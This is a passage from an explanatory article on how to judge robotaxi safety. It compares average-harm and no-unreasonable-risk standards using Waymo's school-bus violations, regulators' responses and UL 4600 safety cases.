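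People who put common errors first can answer that these failures injured few people, if any, while drunk and speeding drivers kill thousands every year. They can also point to East Oltorf Street, where five human drivers passed the same school bus that the Waymo did. Human drivers illegally pass school buses so often that Austin uses cameras to fine them. According to Koopman, only 2 per cent of the drivers Austin catches do it again. A Waymo fleet that repeats the violation dozens of times compares badly with that, even if each car drives carefully on most days.

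### Two standards of safety

These disputes rest on two standards for deciding whether a car is safe enough. One is that a car should cause less harm on average than human drivers do. The other is that it should pose no unreasonable risk in any situation its makers know about, however good its average is.

Suppose a fleet has 100 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 500, and five of the 100 come from one known fault. The company could avoid those five at little cost by keeping its cars off certain roads. The fleet meets the first standard either way, but it meets the second only if the company makes this change. The second standard does not require perfection, because a risk can be reasonable if it is small or very expensive to remove. But it gets stricter as the company discovers more failures, since each one adds to the list of known situations.

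US law on vehicle defects uses the second standard. It requires a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and good performance elsewhere doesn't cancel out the defect. NHTSA therefore treats passing school buses as a problem even without a collision. Waymo cites its mileage to show that its crash rate is low, but when NHTSA opened the school bus investigation, it concluded from the fleet's mileage, about two million miles a week, that similar incidents had probably happened before.

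The DMV also applied the second standard. It did not dispute Waymo's crash record, and it let the company keep driving on city streets. According to Paoletto, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they return to freeways, so a better average crash record will not be enough.

Waymo uses both standards. In public, it answers criticism by citing its average safety record, and after the November recalls it told reporters that its cars reduce crashes from "human impairment, distraction, or error". Yet it restricted its freeway service in April and May, before California's order. Its Safety Board compared the school bus fault with how often human drivers pass buses illegally, and still decided on a recall. Comparing cars with people one situation at a time is a useful compromise between the two standards, because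 good driving in other situations can't hide a weakness.

Koopman wants regulators to enforce the second standard more firmly. He writes that a human driver with dozens of school bus violations would probably have lost their licence, while Waymo faced no visible penalty from the states. He proposes a points system for driverless fleets, in which repeated dangerous violations would force a company to stop operating its cars, either entirely or in the situation where the violations occurred. He also wants federal rules to include basic tests of how cars respond to school buses, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings.

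A reader replied to Koopman that almost everyone commits ten or more moving violations a day, and asked whether we should accept cars that are worse in a few rare cases if they prevent many deaths overall. The answer depends on what would replace the cars. Suppose robotaxis in one city drive 30,000 miles a week at school times, and average human drivers would have three more injury crashes per million miles than the robotaxis. If human drivers replaced the robotaxis at those times, there would be 0.09 extra injury crashes a week, or about one every 11 weeks. If the robotaxis illegally pass 1.5 school buses a week, suspending them would prevent more injuries than it causes only if more than about one pass in 17 injured someone.

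That is probably far more than the real share, so a suspension might do more harm than good by the first standard. But the calculation assumes that human drivers would replace every trip, and it counts a bruise and a child's death equally. It also leaves out less drastic remedies. Routing cars around the buses could remove most of the risk and keep nearly all of the benefit, and a company that can do this has little excuse for accepting the risk. This is the best argument for applying the second standard even if total harm matters most.

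Reimer starts from the average but thinks matching human drivers is only a beginning. He told Sataua that passengers now expect the technology to work perfectly, and that they shouldn't. He thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about what their cars can't yet do. A company following that approach would tell passengers and cities about a weakness with school buses before a school district published the videos.

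### What a safety case requires

A safety case can combine the two standards. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, sets out what a safety case must cover for a vehicle without a human driver. Koopman led the work on it, and Underwriters Laboratories first published it in 2020.

UL 4600 requires a company to state its safety claims, explain why its evidence supports them, and address long lists of possible hazards. The company can leave out a hazard only if it explains why that hazard does not apply. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or a number of test miles. It also covers remote staff, maintenance and software updates, and it requires an independent assessment. After launch, the company has to track measurements that would show if one of its claims was false.

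Part of a safety case for school buses might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the bus's lights and stop arm | Detection tests in varied light and traffic | A car passes without slowing |
| The car stays stopped until the arm folds away | Staged and simulated stops, repeated for every release | A car stops and then moves off, as in autumn 2025 |
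| Remote staff identify active signals correctly | Regular checks using recorded scenes | A wrong answer, as on 12 January 2026 |
| The company finds violations itself | Comparison of car logs with bus-camera reports | A school district reports a violation the company missed |

A claim about the average crash rate could be added to these four, but it could not replace them. Setting out the argument this way also shows how much evidence a software update can invalidate. When Waymo changed its prediction software in August 2025, the evidence for the second claim no longer applied until someone repeated the tests.

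Waymo also builds safety cases, and the method it published in 2023 aims for the absence of unreasonable risk as well as good average performance. Its safety cases did not prevent these failures. A company writes its own safety case and may not foresee the conflict between yielding to a bus and keeping out of its way. An independent assessor can look for such gaps, but finds them about as hard to imagine as the engineers do.

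A safety case is most useful after the first failure, because it shows which claim was wrong and what the company must now prove. UL 4600 does not determine whether the cars may keep driving in the meantime. Waymo made that decision itself in Austin, where it kept its cars on the road at school times, while the DMV made it for California's freeways.
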